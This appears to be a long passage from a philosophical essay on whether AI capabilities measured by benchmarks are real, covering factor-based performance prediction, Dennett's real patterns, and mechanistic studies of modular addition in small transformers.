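A successful prediction supports realism only if it was more likely on the realist's account than on rival accounts. Predicting a missing leaderboard score gives realism little support, because success is likely on every account. Predictions about a new kind of task, a new developer's models, or a deliberately altered model are riskier, because a correlation found in the old data might not carry over.

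### Predicting strong models from weak ones

An early success came from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks and calculated principal components. The first accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They then described each model by three numbers, S, and predicted its performance on some further task by

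performance ≈ σ(β · S + α)

Here β holds a weight for each component, α is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1.

To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and predicted the results of 30 models trained with more. The tests included tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because small models fail at them and large ones seem to improve abruptly. The component scores predicted the larger models' results much more accurately than training compute did, often using data from smaller models that performed only slightly above chance.

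The predictions for agent tasks were riskier because none of the benchmarks behind the components required a model to act over many steps. Even so, a formula based on the components, fitted only to models that scored well below GPT-4, predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks. The test set was small, containing only the top 10% of models on each collection. The programming benchmark had much of the weight in the formula, so the success may have depended on skills that programming and agent tasks share.

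Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models. The curves extrapolated well, which largely removes the worry that they chose their method after seeing the results. But the two models they single out as the most capable, Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B, belong to series already in the sample, so the check tested the curves mainly on new generations of models and less on models from new developers.

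How much does this help the realist? Ruan and colleagues called their components general, reasoning and programming capabilities, but the predictions can't support those names. As with factor loadings, turning the axes by a matrix T changes nothing that we can check, provided that we turn the weights as well:

(Tβ) · (TS) = β · S

Accurate predictions are therefore evidence that three numbers are enough, but not that one of them is reasoning.

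Ruan and colleagues also state that S is a function of observed scores, not a latent variable to be estimated, so all of these predictions came from a summary of scores alone. A realist can answer that the summary may predict well because it approximates a cause. That is possible, but the predictions would look the same if the components approximated several causes that usually increase together.

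### One scale for models and benchmarks

A single number can predict a good deal too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. This is the Rasch model applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, except that each benchmark has its own slope.

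On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4 has 1.60. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. GPT-5 should score σ(3 × 0.65), or 88%, and GPT-4 should score σ(3 × −0.40), or 23%.

The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common. If model A has a score only on an easy benchmark and model B only on a hard one, a third model's scores on both show how much harder the second benchmark is. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible number, and relied on many such overlaps.

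Epoch AI uses the method for its Capabilities Index, which it now calculates from 41 benchmarks. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values are arbitrary, because the predicted scores would be the same if Epoch AI added the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or stretched the scale and reduced the slopes to match. This is not an argument against realism, since the zero and the unit of the Celsius scale are also conventions.

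A model's index can also change when data arrive about other models, just as any estimate can change with more evidence. Splitting one benchmark into two halves could change the estimates too, which is more troubling. Ho and colleagues point out that the split would roughly double the benchmark's weight, although no model would have answered any question differently. They think that working with individual questions could help, but few benchmarks have published results in that detail.

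Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says it captures a broad underlying capability, but warns that it can overestimate models whose developers optimised for particular benchmarks. Although this warning sounds realist, an instrumentalist can treat it like the earlier argument from error and read it as a claim about how such models will do on other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say that one number "of course" cannot capture everything a model can do, and that they assumed it could for simplicity.

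The formula fits well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. However, those scores were also used to determine the capabilities and difficulties, so the 81% figure shows how well the scale summarises the data, but is little evidence of how well it predicts.

A comparison with time horizons is a better test. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon as the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of METR's models and tested it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variance. The median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data to compare was 62%, and SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, did worse than predicting the average time horizon for every model.

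Realists should want results like this, because the index predicted a measurement that other people made using different tasks. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because capability scores and time horizons both rise with release date. It would be stronger if the prediction held among models released within a few months of one another.

### Predicting from what a task demands

All of these methods use correlations across models. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, started with the tasks instead. They wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as kinds of reasoning and knowledge, and had a language model rate each question from 63 tasks on every rubric. They could then plot how often an AI model succeeded at each level of demand. The model's ability on a rubric is roughly the level at which it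 succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model usually solves questions that need level 2 reasoning and fails those that need level 4. Once someone has rated a question from a benchmark the model has never taken, we can predict how the model will do on it. For 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on these demand ratings. It did better than predictors that used the text of the questions instead, and its advantage was largest on new tasks and new benchmarks.

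These predictions support realism because they extend to new benchmarks and concern which questions a single model gets right, whereas a factor from a leaderboard describes only differences between models. But the rubrics may have worked because they describe the questions well, in which case we learn less from their success about what makes a model capable. An instrumentalist can accept that some questions really require more steps of reasoning without supposing that one property of the model meets all such demands.

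### Size and release date

If the latent scores track something real, it might only be model size, and Kearns argues that it largely is. He fitted a five-factor model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and its scores rose with the number of parameters. When he removed the part of each subtask score that size predicted, the mean correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

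We can estimate from this how much size explains. If size accounts for a share s² of the variance in each of two benchmarks, and they correlate at r, then removing its influence leaves a correlation of

(r − s²) / (1 − s²)

A fall from 0.64 to 0.48 implies that size accounts for about 31% of the variance in a typical subtask (s² ≈ 0.31). To reduce the correlation to zero, it would have to account for 64%, but the highest figure Kearns found for any subtask was 52%. This calculation is rough because his correlations compare ranks and his subtasks vary, but size, measured by the number of parameters, still can't be the whole explanation. The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale, since it leaves out the amount of training text.

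Kearns then built a model in which size influences several latent capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. He takes this as evidence that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But he had also converted the scores from percentages to log-odds, which stretch out differences near the ends of the scale. An ordinary factor model of the converted scores, with no information about size, gave almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). So the conversion, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have removed the dominant factor.

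Kearns's test on new tasks counts against the idea that the latent scores are only a proxy for model size. He left out each subtask in turn, estimated capabilities from the others, and used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to predict the performance of the top 20%.

| Prediction based on | Average squared error, top 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Latent capabilities, with size as an influence | 1.16 |
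| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

Latent capability scores and principal component scores both predict better than model size on all 19 subtasks. The difference between the two kinds of score isn't statistically significant (p = 0.64), and a single subtask, which asks when someone was free during the day, accounts for 70% of it. This test therefore gives little support to the view that latent variables predict better because they are closer to the real causes.

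Some of these predictions failed badly. In "Web of lies", a model must work out whether a person in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. The latent capability model's error on this task was 0.48 for the weaker models used to fit it and 4.84 for the top fifth. One likely reason is that most of the weaker models were guessing, so their scores gave little information about how better models would do. Even the successful predictions only covered puzzles from the same collection, in the same format, answered by the same models.

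Developers often don't publish the number of parameters in their newest models, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts for release date instead. It uses data from 96 model configurations (a model at one setting of reasoning effort) with complete scores on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with tools, such as handling a bank customer's request.

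The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in scores on that factor. After Zhu subtracted the trend over time from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. If the factor had reflected only that trend, its share should have fallen much further. But the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 32.7 percentage points to a rise of 5.3, so the data don't establish that release date made any difference to the share.

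Zhu also converted the scores to log-odds, which raised the first factor's share of the variance to 91.8%, whereas in Kearns's work the share had fallen. The difference may be partly because Zhu calculates the share before rotating the factors. Either way, how much of the variance general ability explains depends on the analyst's choices.

Adjusting for size or date can also remove too much. Subtracting the effect of age from children's shoe sizes and vocabularies removes a misleading correlation between the two, but it also removes most of the real differences in vocabulary. Similarly, if larger or newer models reason better because of how their developers trained them, the adjustment removes real differences in reasoning. It can show whether scores still correlate among models of the same size or date, but not whether the differences it removed were real.

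### One ability or several

Zhu separately asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, so under the rule set in advance, the answer was no. But in predicting each economic benchmark from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than a single average.

| Prediction based on | Variance explained in the economic benchmarks |
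|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First factor alone | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |

Using three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The gain was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of a special economic ability. It suggests that all twelve benchmarks contain some structure that a single average misses.

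The plain average is itself a reasonable estimate of general ability and did well, so the 11% is less damaging to realism about general ability than it looks. Zhu notes that the data only weakly determine the direction of the leading factor, so the method may have chosen a poor direction.

The advantage of three factors held for the two linear methods Zhu tried. It reversed for two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds. There, using three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. If better prediction showed that the extra abilities were real, their reality would depend on the prediction method. It is more likely that the tree methods had too few models to learn from, since they also predicted worse than the linear methods from the average. If so, the extra structure is probably real, but these results can't show that it corresponds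 to particular abilities.

### Riskier predictions

Zhu left the other economic benchmarks among the predictors, so a banking test could help to predict a test of professional work. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four at once would be a sharper test, because it would show whether academic benchmarks predict performance on economic tasks in general. Even with the extra help, some errors were large. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a version of the model that Google had credited with double the reasoning performance of its predecessor, did worse on GDPval, a test of professional work, than its other scores predicted. One such error proves little, because in any set of 96 some model has to be among the furthest from its predicted score. Still, a large gain in "reasoning" on one benchmark may not carry over to paid work.

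Prediction errors are more informative when they follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found errors that resemble "Claudiness". Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. No single capability score could correct both errors, since raising Claude's score would improve the first prediction and worsen the second. Because the errors differ by developer, a harder test than leaving out models at random would be to leave out every model from one developer and predict their scores from other developers' models. If the predictions stayed accurate across developers with different methods, shared training habits would be a less plausible explanation for their success.

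Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the trend in the best capability scores up to September 2024 and found that it would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores, because developers had begun building reasoning models. The error came from assuming that capability would keep growing at the same rate. It doesn't count against the capability scale, which could still describe the new models.

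Altered models are the hardest case for predictions based only on correlation. If a developer trains a model further until it does much better on a few benchmarks, the model's index will rise, and so will its predicted scores on benchmarks the developer ignored. Those predictions will fail if the training improved only narrow skills. Epoch AI expects discrepancies in the other direction too, since a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

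Ruan and colleagues came closest to a prediction of this kind when they studied chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They predicted how well strong models would do with this technique on a benchmark of school mathematics, but they fitted the curve to weaker models that were already using it. They therefore did not predict from a model's ordinary scores alone how the technique would affect that model.

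## Capabilities as real patterns

Instrumentalists hold that a capability construct can predict well without naming anything real. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that for some things, including beliefs, predicting well is most of what being real amounts to. If we throw a brick at someone, we can predict that he will duck, because he will believe that it is about to hit him. Such predictions work only because people's behavior has some regularity, and Dennett counts beliefs as real because talk of beliefs describes that regularity so well. He doesn't require each belief to match a structure in the brain. A capability could be real in the same way, as a regularity in what a model gets right and wrong.

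### Stripes and gliders

Dennett's simplest example is a set of six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program printed them all as black and white stripes, which he calls "bar code", and reversed some dots at random. It reversed 1% of the dots in the cleanest picture, 25% in two others, and 50% in the last, where no stripes are visible.

Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot. The sender can instead describe the stripes and list the exceptions. In the most efficient code, the exceptions take about 73 bits at 1% noise, 730 at 25% and 900 at 50%. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description. The stripes are therefore real in the pictures with 25% noise but not in the one with 50%, although the same program printed them all.

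His other example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell will be off. The cells never move, but one pattern of five on cells, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four ticks. Someone who knows this can predict that a glider will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 ticks, without calculating the state of any cell, if nothing gets in its way.

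In principle, one could build a computer out of gliders and similar objects and have it play chess. A spectator who recognised the chess player could predict its next move by looking for a good one. A spectator who used only the rule would have to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett calls the first method the intentional stance, predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. It sometimes fails, for example if the chess program is weak, but Dennett thinks some errors are worth accepting to save so much work.

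### Compressing a table of scores

We can apply Dennett's test to benchmark scores. Suppose that 100 models have taken 12 benchmarks, which is about the size of Zhu's data, and that one factor accounts for 79.4% of the variance in each benchmark. Once we know a model's factor score, the remaining variance in each of its benchmark scores is 20.6%, so the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.45. Halving the spread of a number saves one bit, because there are half as many values to tell apart. Here the saving is slightly larger:

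½ log₂(1/0.206) ≈ 1.14 bits per score

The shorter description also has to include the 100 factor scores and 12 loadings. The table allows 8 bits for each and compares this case with one that has only five benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Scores | Bits saved | Bits for factor scores and loadings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,370 | 896 | About 470 bits shorter |
| 5 | 500 | 570 | 840 | About 270 bits longer |

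Both cases need 100 factor scores, but with five benchmarks each factor score helps predict fewer results. At this precision, the factor saves space only with eight or more benchmarks. With twelve, the full table takes about 6,440 bits if we record benchmark scores to the nearest tenth of a standard deviation, and the factor shortens it by only 7%.

Compression has an advantage over model fit as a test of whether a pattern is real. The Rasch model fits coin tosses perfectly, but a long series of fair tosses almost never has a description much shorter than the list of results. If all 1,200 scores were random, the best single component would still account for about 15% of the variance by chance, but it would save only about 140 bits, far fewer than the 896 needed to describe the component.

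The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. If models instead came in two kinds, strong and weak, the description could use one bit per model to record its kind instead of eight bits to record a factor score. Compression can therefore help to show whether models fall into distinct kinds or along a smooth scale, which correlations alone can't show.

The choice of 8 bits matters more. At 5 bits each, the factor scores and loadings for five benchmarks take only 525 bits and still save about 560 bits in encoding the benchmark scores. The sender can also leave out the factor scores. To do this, the sender gives a model's first benchmark score in full, uses it to predict the second, uses both to predict the third, and so on, and sends only the errors. The receiver needs the loadings, which determine the correlations, but doesn't need θ for any model. With five benchmarks,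 this method saves about 350 bits, and the loadings take 40.

So the five benchmarks contain a real pattern by Dennett's standard, which requires only that some shorter description exist. But this gives little support to realism about θ, because the method that leaves θ out also gives the shorter description with twelve benchmarks. Compression has shown only that the correlations form a real pattern, and sampling or mutualism could produce the same pattern.

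A factor describes differences between models, but the test also works on a single model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, half of which need at most three steps of reasoning. It solves 90% of these and 10% of the longer ones, so it gets half of all the questions right. Anyone who has the questions can reconstruct its results from that rule and about 470 bits of exceptions. This pattern is closer than a factor to what people usually mean when they say a model can reason through three steps.

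### A stricter test

In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross required more of a real pattern than compression. *Real patterns and indispensability*, by Suñé and Martínez, explains Ladyman and Ross's two conditions. The pattern must be projectible, meaning we can use it to calculate cases nobody has observed yet. It must also not be redundant, meaning that leaving it out would lose information about the data.

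A factor fitted to 100 models meets the first condition if it also works for new models or benchmarks. A formula that only reproduces an existing table would fail. Ruan and colleagues' successful forecasts for newer models are evidence that such a factor can meet this condition. The factor would fail the second condition if a model's size made it redundant. Kearns found that his subtasks still correlated after he adjusted for the number of parameters, which suggests that this measure of size, at least, doesn't make the factor redundant.

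Suñé and Martínez show that Ladyman and Ross's definition fails to exclude some redundant patterns. They imagine a file that contains the same 600 megabytes of random digits twice. The first 200 megabytes are a real pattern, since they recur, but the definition also admits those 200 megabytes with another 200 of unrelated digits attached. Their repair is to discard a pattern Q if there is a simpler pattern P that makes it superfluous:

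K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P) and K(P) < K(Q)

Here K(D | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces the data D when given P as input, and K(P) is the length of the shortest program that produces P. The first part means that, once we have P, adding Q doesn't shorten the program for D at all.

This repair also rules out the rival versions of θ that add rescaled dice rolls to the best estimate. Those versions are redundant because the dice rolls carry no information about the scores. The estimate itself is not ruled out, but it is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, which is what instrumentalists already took θ to be.

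Suñé and Martínez also warn that anyone can make a string of digits count as a real pattern by creating a dataset that contains it twice. They think such definitions are interesting only for data that come from the world through actual research, and they leave open which data qualify. Benchmark tables are hard to classify because the models' answers are real data but evaluators choose the questions. A developer who publishes two nearly identical benchmarks creates a pattern that provides little information about any model.

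Ladyman offers a partial remedy in *Patterns All The Way Up*, arguing that scientists accept something as real when it shows up in different kinds of measurement. The physicist Henri Poincaré came to accept atoms because very different processes gave matching estimates of their number. In the Game of Life, by contrast, we can identify a glider only from one kind of data, the states of the cells. By this standard, a general ability inferred only from question-and-answer benchmarks has weak support. Ho and colleagues found that such an ability also predicts the length of tasks an AI agent can complete, which gives it somewhat more support, although those tasks are tests too.

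### What each side gains

If capabilities are real patterns, realists can claim that they exist before anyone notices them. A model can therefore have a capability that nobody has tested for, and an evaluator who says the model lacks it is wrong. But this view doesn't support the further claim that there is a hidden quantity behind the scores.

Dennett contrasts his view with Jerry Fodor's. Fodor thought beliefs were real only if a cleaner version of the pattern existed as structures in the brain, with noise added on the way to behaviour. The factor model similarly treats benchmark scores as θ plus errors. To show that a pattern doesn't need a cleaner original, Dennett made a second set of stripes. He scattered black dots so that they were densest around five positions, then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line and gave all three the majority colour. Fairly sharp stripes emerged,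 although no clean stripes had existed at any stage.

Instrumentalists can choose a description for its usefulness. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot by assuming plain stripes and accepting many errors. Brown finds a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but must calculate more. Both get rich from betting, and Dennett sees no reason to call only one of their patterns real. An evaluator could likewise use one factor for a quick comparison and several for detailed forecasts. In the example with twelve benchmarks, a second factor stored at 8 bits would save space only if it raised the variance explained from 79.4% to about 93%.

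Dennett's view is hard to classify as realism or instrumentalism. He declined to call it either, because he thought it was clearer than the labels. Ladyman and Ross accept a version of instrumentalism about individual objects, "chairs and electrons alike", but are realists about what science describes. Millhouse (2021) argues that the extent of Dennett's realism is unclear and proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a physical system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it. For a language model, this would rule out interpretations of "reasoning" that need a long list of special cases.

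The real-patterns view rules out the idea that patterns exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett points out that people have got rich by selling astrology to others, but never by betting on it. An instrumentalist can accept this too, since astrology predicts badly. Realists and instrumentalists still disagree about whether a capability helps cause a model's scores, and compression alone can't settle that.

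### Too many patterns

If any useful compression is enough to make a pattern real, the standard may seem too lenient, because several descriptions can compress the same data. Rotated factors are an easy case, since they imply the same correlations and so save the same number of bits. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of a person's beliefs to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature with different numbers. The comparison suits rotated factors well.

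Dennett thinks that other rival interpretations differ in substance. He imagines two interpretations of a woman called Ella that agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but only one predicts that she will kill herself. If each interpretation is right in some of the cases where they disagree, and the errors follow no pattern, he holds that there are two real patterns in her behaviour. On his view, no deeper fact would then make one of the interpretations correct, even if she did kill herself.

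This is hard to accept about Ella, and a permanent tie seems less likely for language models. If two accounts of a model's reasoning predict different answers to certain questions, evaluators can write thousands more questions like them and give them to fresh copies of the same model. Ties could still occur, but a tie on today's benchmarks is usually a reason to collect more data.

Dennett also distinguishes existing from being worth attention. He defines his "lost sock center" as the middle of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless to science. An average of twelve benchmarks with randomly chosen weights would also be well defined, but probably not much more useful.

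### Can a pattern cause anything?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that a pattern in scores is an effect of whatever produced them. Dennett replies in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has thereby found a causal power. For example, a restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning to passers-by predicts the crowd better than its colour or typography does.

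"Thereby" is too strong, since a barometer can predict the temperature on a mountain without affecting it. The sign is a better example because the restaurant can change the wording and watch the crowd, and Dennett mentions testing by manipulation. Evaluators can also change how many steps a question requires and see whether a model still solves it. This can show that the number of steps affects success, but to show that the model's reasoning ability affects success, they would have to change the model.

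Ladyman, who otherwise relies heavily on real patterns, denies that gliders are causes. He argues that the cells don't really interact, and that the mechanism is hidden in whatever carries out the computation. If this argument applied to everything that runs on a computer, it would also count against capabilities in language models. But his standard seems too strict. A glider passes an ordinary test for being a cause, since deleting its five cells changes what happens where it was heading.

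### Beliefs and grammar in language models

Most writers who apply Dennett's ideas to language models discuss understanding or belief, and they rarely discuss benchmark factors. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) used the intentional stance to defend talk of "understanding" in such models when they were much weaker. It noted that people say a chainsaw "doesn't want to start" without supposing it is conscious, because talking this way is convenient when they have no simpler explanation.

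*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) regards such phrases as harmless only while everyone knows that they are shorthand. People may say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, but nobody tries to correct the watch by talking to it. It is easier to forget that the phrases are shorthand when they describe language models, which often behave like people despite being built very differently. The paper doesn't claim that it could never be right to describe such a system in terms of beliefs or reasons.

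In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) argue that people attribute understanding to one another without observing it directly, because assuming it simplifies a very complicated system and predicts what the other person will do. They would judge models on a similar basis, asking when it is reasonable to treat a model as understanding rather than whether it "really" understands. They also recommend giving a model each test item several times and in different words, which would show how noisy the supposed pattern is.

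These patterns may contain a lot of noise. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often helpful, but finds that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. For example, a model may read a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it. In Dennett's terms, attributing a belief that changes with every prompt does little to shorten our description of the model's behavior, because we have to list the prompts as exceptions. The same would be true of attributing a reasoning ability that disappeared whenever someone reworded the question.

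*AI and World Models* (2026) rejects the intentional stance for language models, arguing that they contain no beliefs or intelligence and only use word patterns common in their training data. This doesn't refute Dennett, who never required beliefs to be things inside the system. But it is a fair warning about how people use the stance, since they tend to attribute mental states to anything that can converse, often before checking whether doing so helps predict its behavior.

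The closest parallel to capability constructs comes from linguistics. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that the structures in theories of grammar are real patterns in both people and language models, even if no single circuit in either corresponds to them. Nefdt and Ladyman had already questioned this use of the idea in *The language of real patterns*. Their doubts included whether the patterns belong to the language or to the head, and whether this use gets the idea backwards, since in the Game of Life complex patterns come from simple rules.

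*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* replies that language is messy underneath and that a theory of grammar is a high-level account of it, so beliefs are a better comparison than gliders. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese without ever having had the thought, so probably no single thing in the head is this belief. In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) similarly think that language models can capture the modal structure of a language (roughly, what is possible in it and what isn't) without revealing all the mechanisms behind it.

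## One capability, different mechanisms

Two models can get the same questions right and wrong but compute their answers differently. Whether they have the same capability is a version of a question philosophers have long asked about minds.

### Octopuses, jade and corkscrews

In the 1960s Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to any one kind of brain state, because an octopus can presumably feel pain with a nervous system very unlike ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out the argument in two premises: distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind, and when they do, the mental kind can't be identical to any one of them.

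Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences other than psychology. Economists have laws about money, although coins, cheques and strings of shells have no interesting physical property in common. Similarly, generalisations about AI models that reason well could be true even if those models had no mechanism in common. This helps realists, because they would not need to find the same mechanism in every model.

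Jaegwon Kim objected in 1992 with the example of jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist finds that every piece of jade in her collection is green, but all the pieces are jadeite. She has learned nothing about nephrite, so she has little reason to believe that all jade is green. If "reasoning" covers two equally different mechanisms, we may learn little about models with one from experiments on models with the other. But such differences don't always prevent generalisation. An economist can apply what she learned from coins to cheques, as long as people accept both as payment.

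Bechtel and Mundale (1999) suspected that multiple realisation is rarer than philosophers think. Philosophers tend to describe mental states coarsely, counting hunger as the same state in people and octopuses, but they describe brain states so finely that any difference makes two kinds. Polger and Shapiro add that a difference counts only if it affects how a thing does its job. A red corkscrew and a blue one work in the same way, but a corkscrew with levers works differently from one that you pull. Different weights alone don't make two AI models a case of multiple realisation, since two training runs practically never end with the same weights.

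### Adding on a circle

Researchers have studied one task, modular addition, closely enough to apply these standards. In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus, as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. Its training data contained 30% of all possible pairs. The network quickly memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to solve nearly all of the remaining pairs.

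Its method is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart. The numbers 3 and 5 are then at 154.3° and 257.1°. These angles add up to 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, which is the position of 1. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, so it has to add angles with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives every candidate answer c a score, called a logit, and chooses the highest:

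logit(c) = cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/7

The whole number k is the frequency. When k is 2, each number is two places further round the circle than the one before. The network adds up the logits from several frequencies. For 3 + 5, two frequencies give these results.

| Candidate answers | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
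| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The correct answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 1.60 with both, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is further away on the other.

The network with a modulus of 113 relied on five frequencies, and a formula using only those five accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five, performance fell to chance, but removing all the others slightly improved it. They also found that the mechanism had formed gradually, before the network's accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. Before that rise, someone who looked only at test scores would have concluded that the network had learned only the training pairs.

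### The Clock and the Pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this method the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 5, 2 + 4 and 8 + 10 all make 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the straight line through 3 and 9. Every answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The method is named after the slices that these lines divide the circle into.

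The Pizza fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. More generally, the Pizza's logit is the Clock's logit multiplied by

|cos(w(a − b)/2)|

which shrinks as the numbers get further apart on the circle. All the pairs in this table add up to 1 with a modulus of 7. The last two columns show how far the correct answer leads the next best when k is 1.

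| Pair | Steps apart | Clock's lead | Pizza's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 2 and 6 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Using several circles hides the weakness, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that could both add perfectly modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, whose attention layer sets how much weight to give each part of the input. Attention lets a network multiply, which the Clock algorithm requires. The researchers fixed the attention weights in the other network, so it couldn't multiply this way, but it could still compute the absolute values that the Pizza algorithm requires.

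| Measure | Fixed attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

Gradient symmetricity compares the effects of slightly changing each input. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two points, so making the same small change to either point has the same effect. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on how far apart the inputs are, as it does in the Pizza.

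For the last row, Zhong and colleagues deleted everything in the networks' number representations except three circles. Only the network with fixed attention then made mistakes. With a single circle, that network solved 32.8% of the sums, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs. The other network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention and found a clear switch from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others found different solutions that used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left the details of those methods for later work.

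### Two algorithms or one?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the example with a modulus of 7, the frequency k = 1 gives positive logits to 0, 1 and 2, while k = 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5, so only 1 gets a positive logit from both. Any network that combines frequencies narrows down the answer in this way, however it computes each frequency's contribution.

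In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and claim that the Clock does not occur naturally. They downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined the inputs to the neurons after the attention layer. At that point, a Clock should have placed each pair on a circle according to its sum. Instead, both networks had the filled disc of midpoints that the Pizza produces. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed much the same pattern, with or without learned attention.

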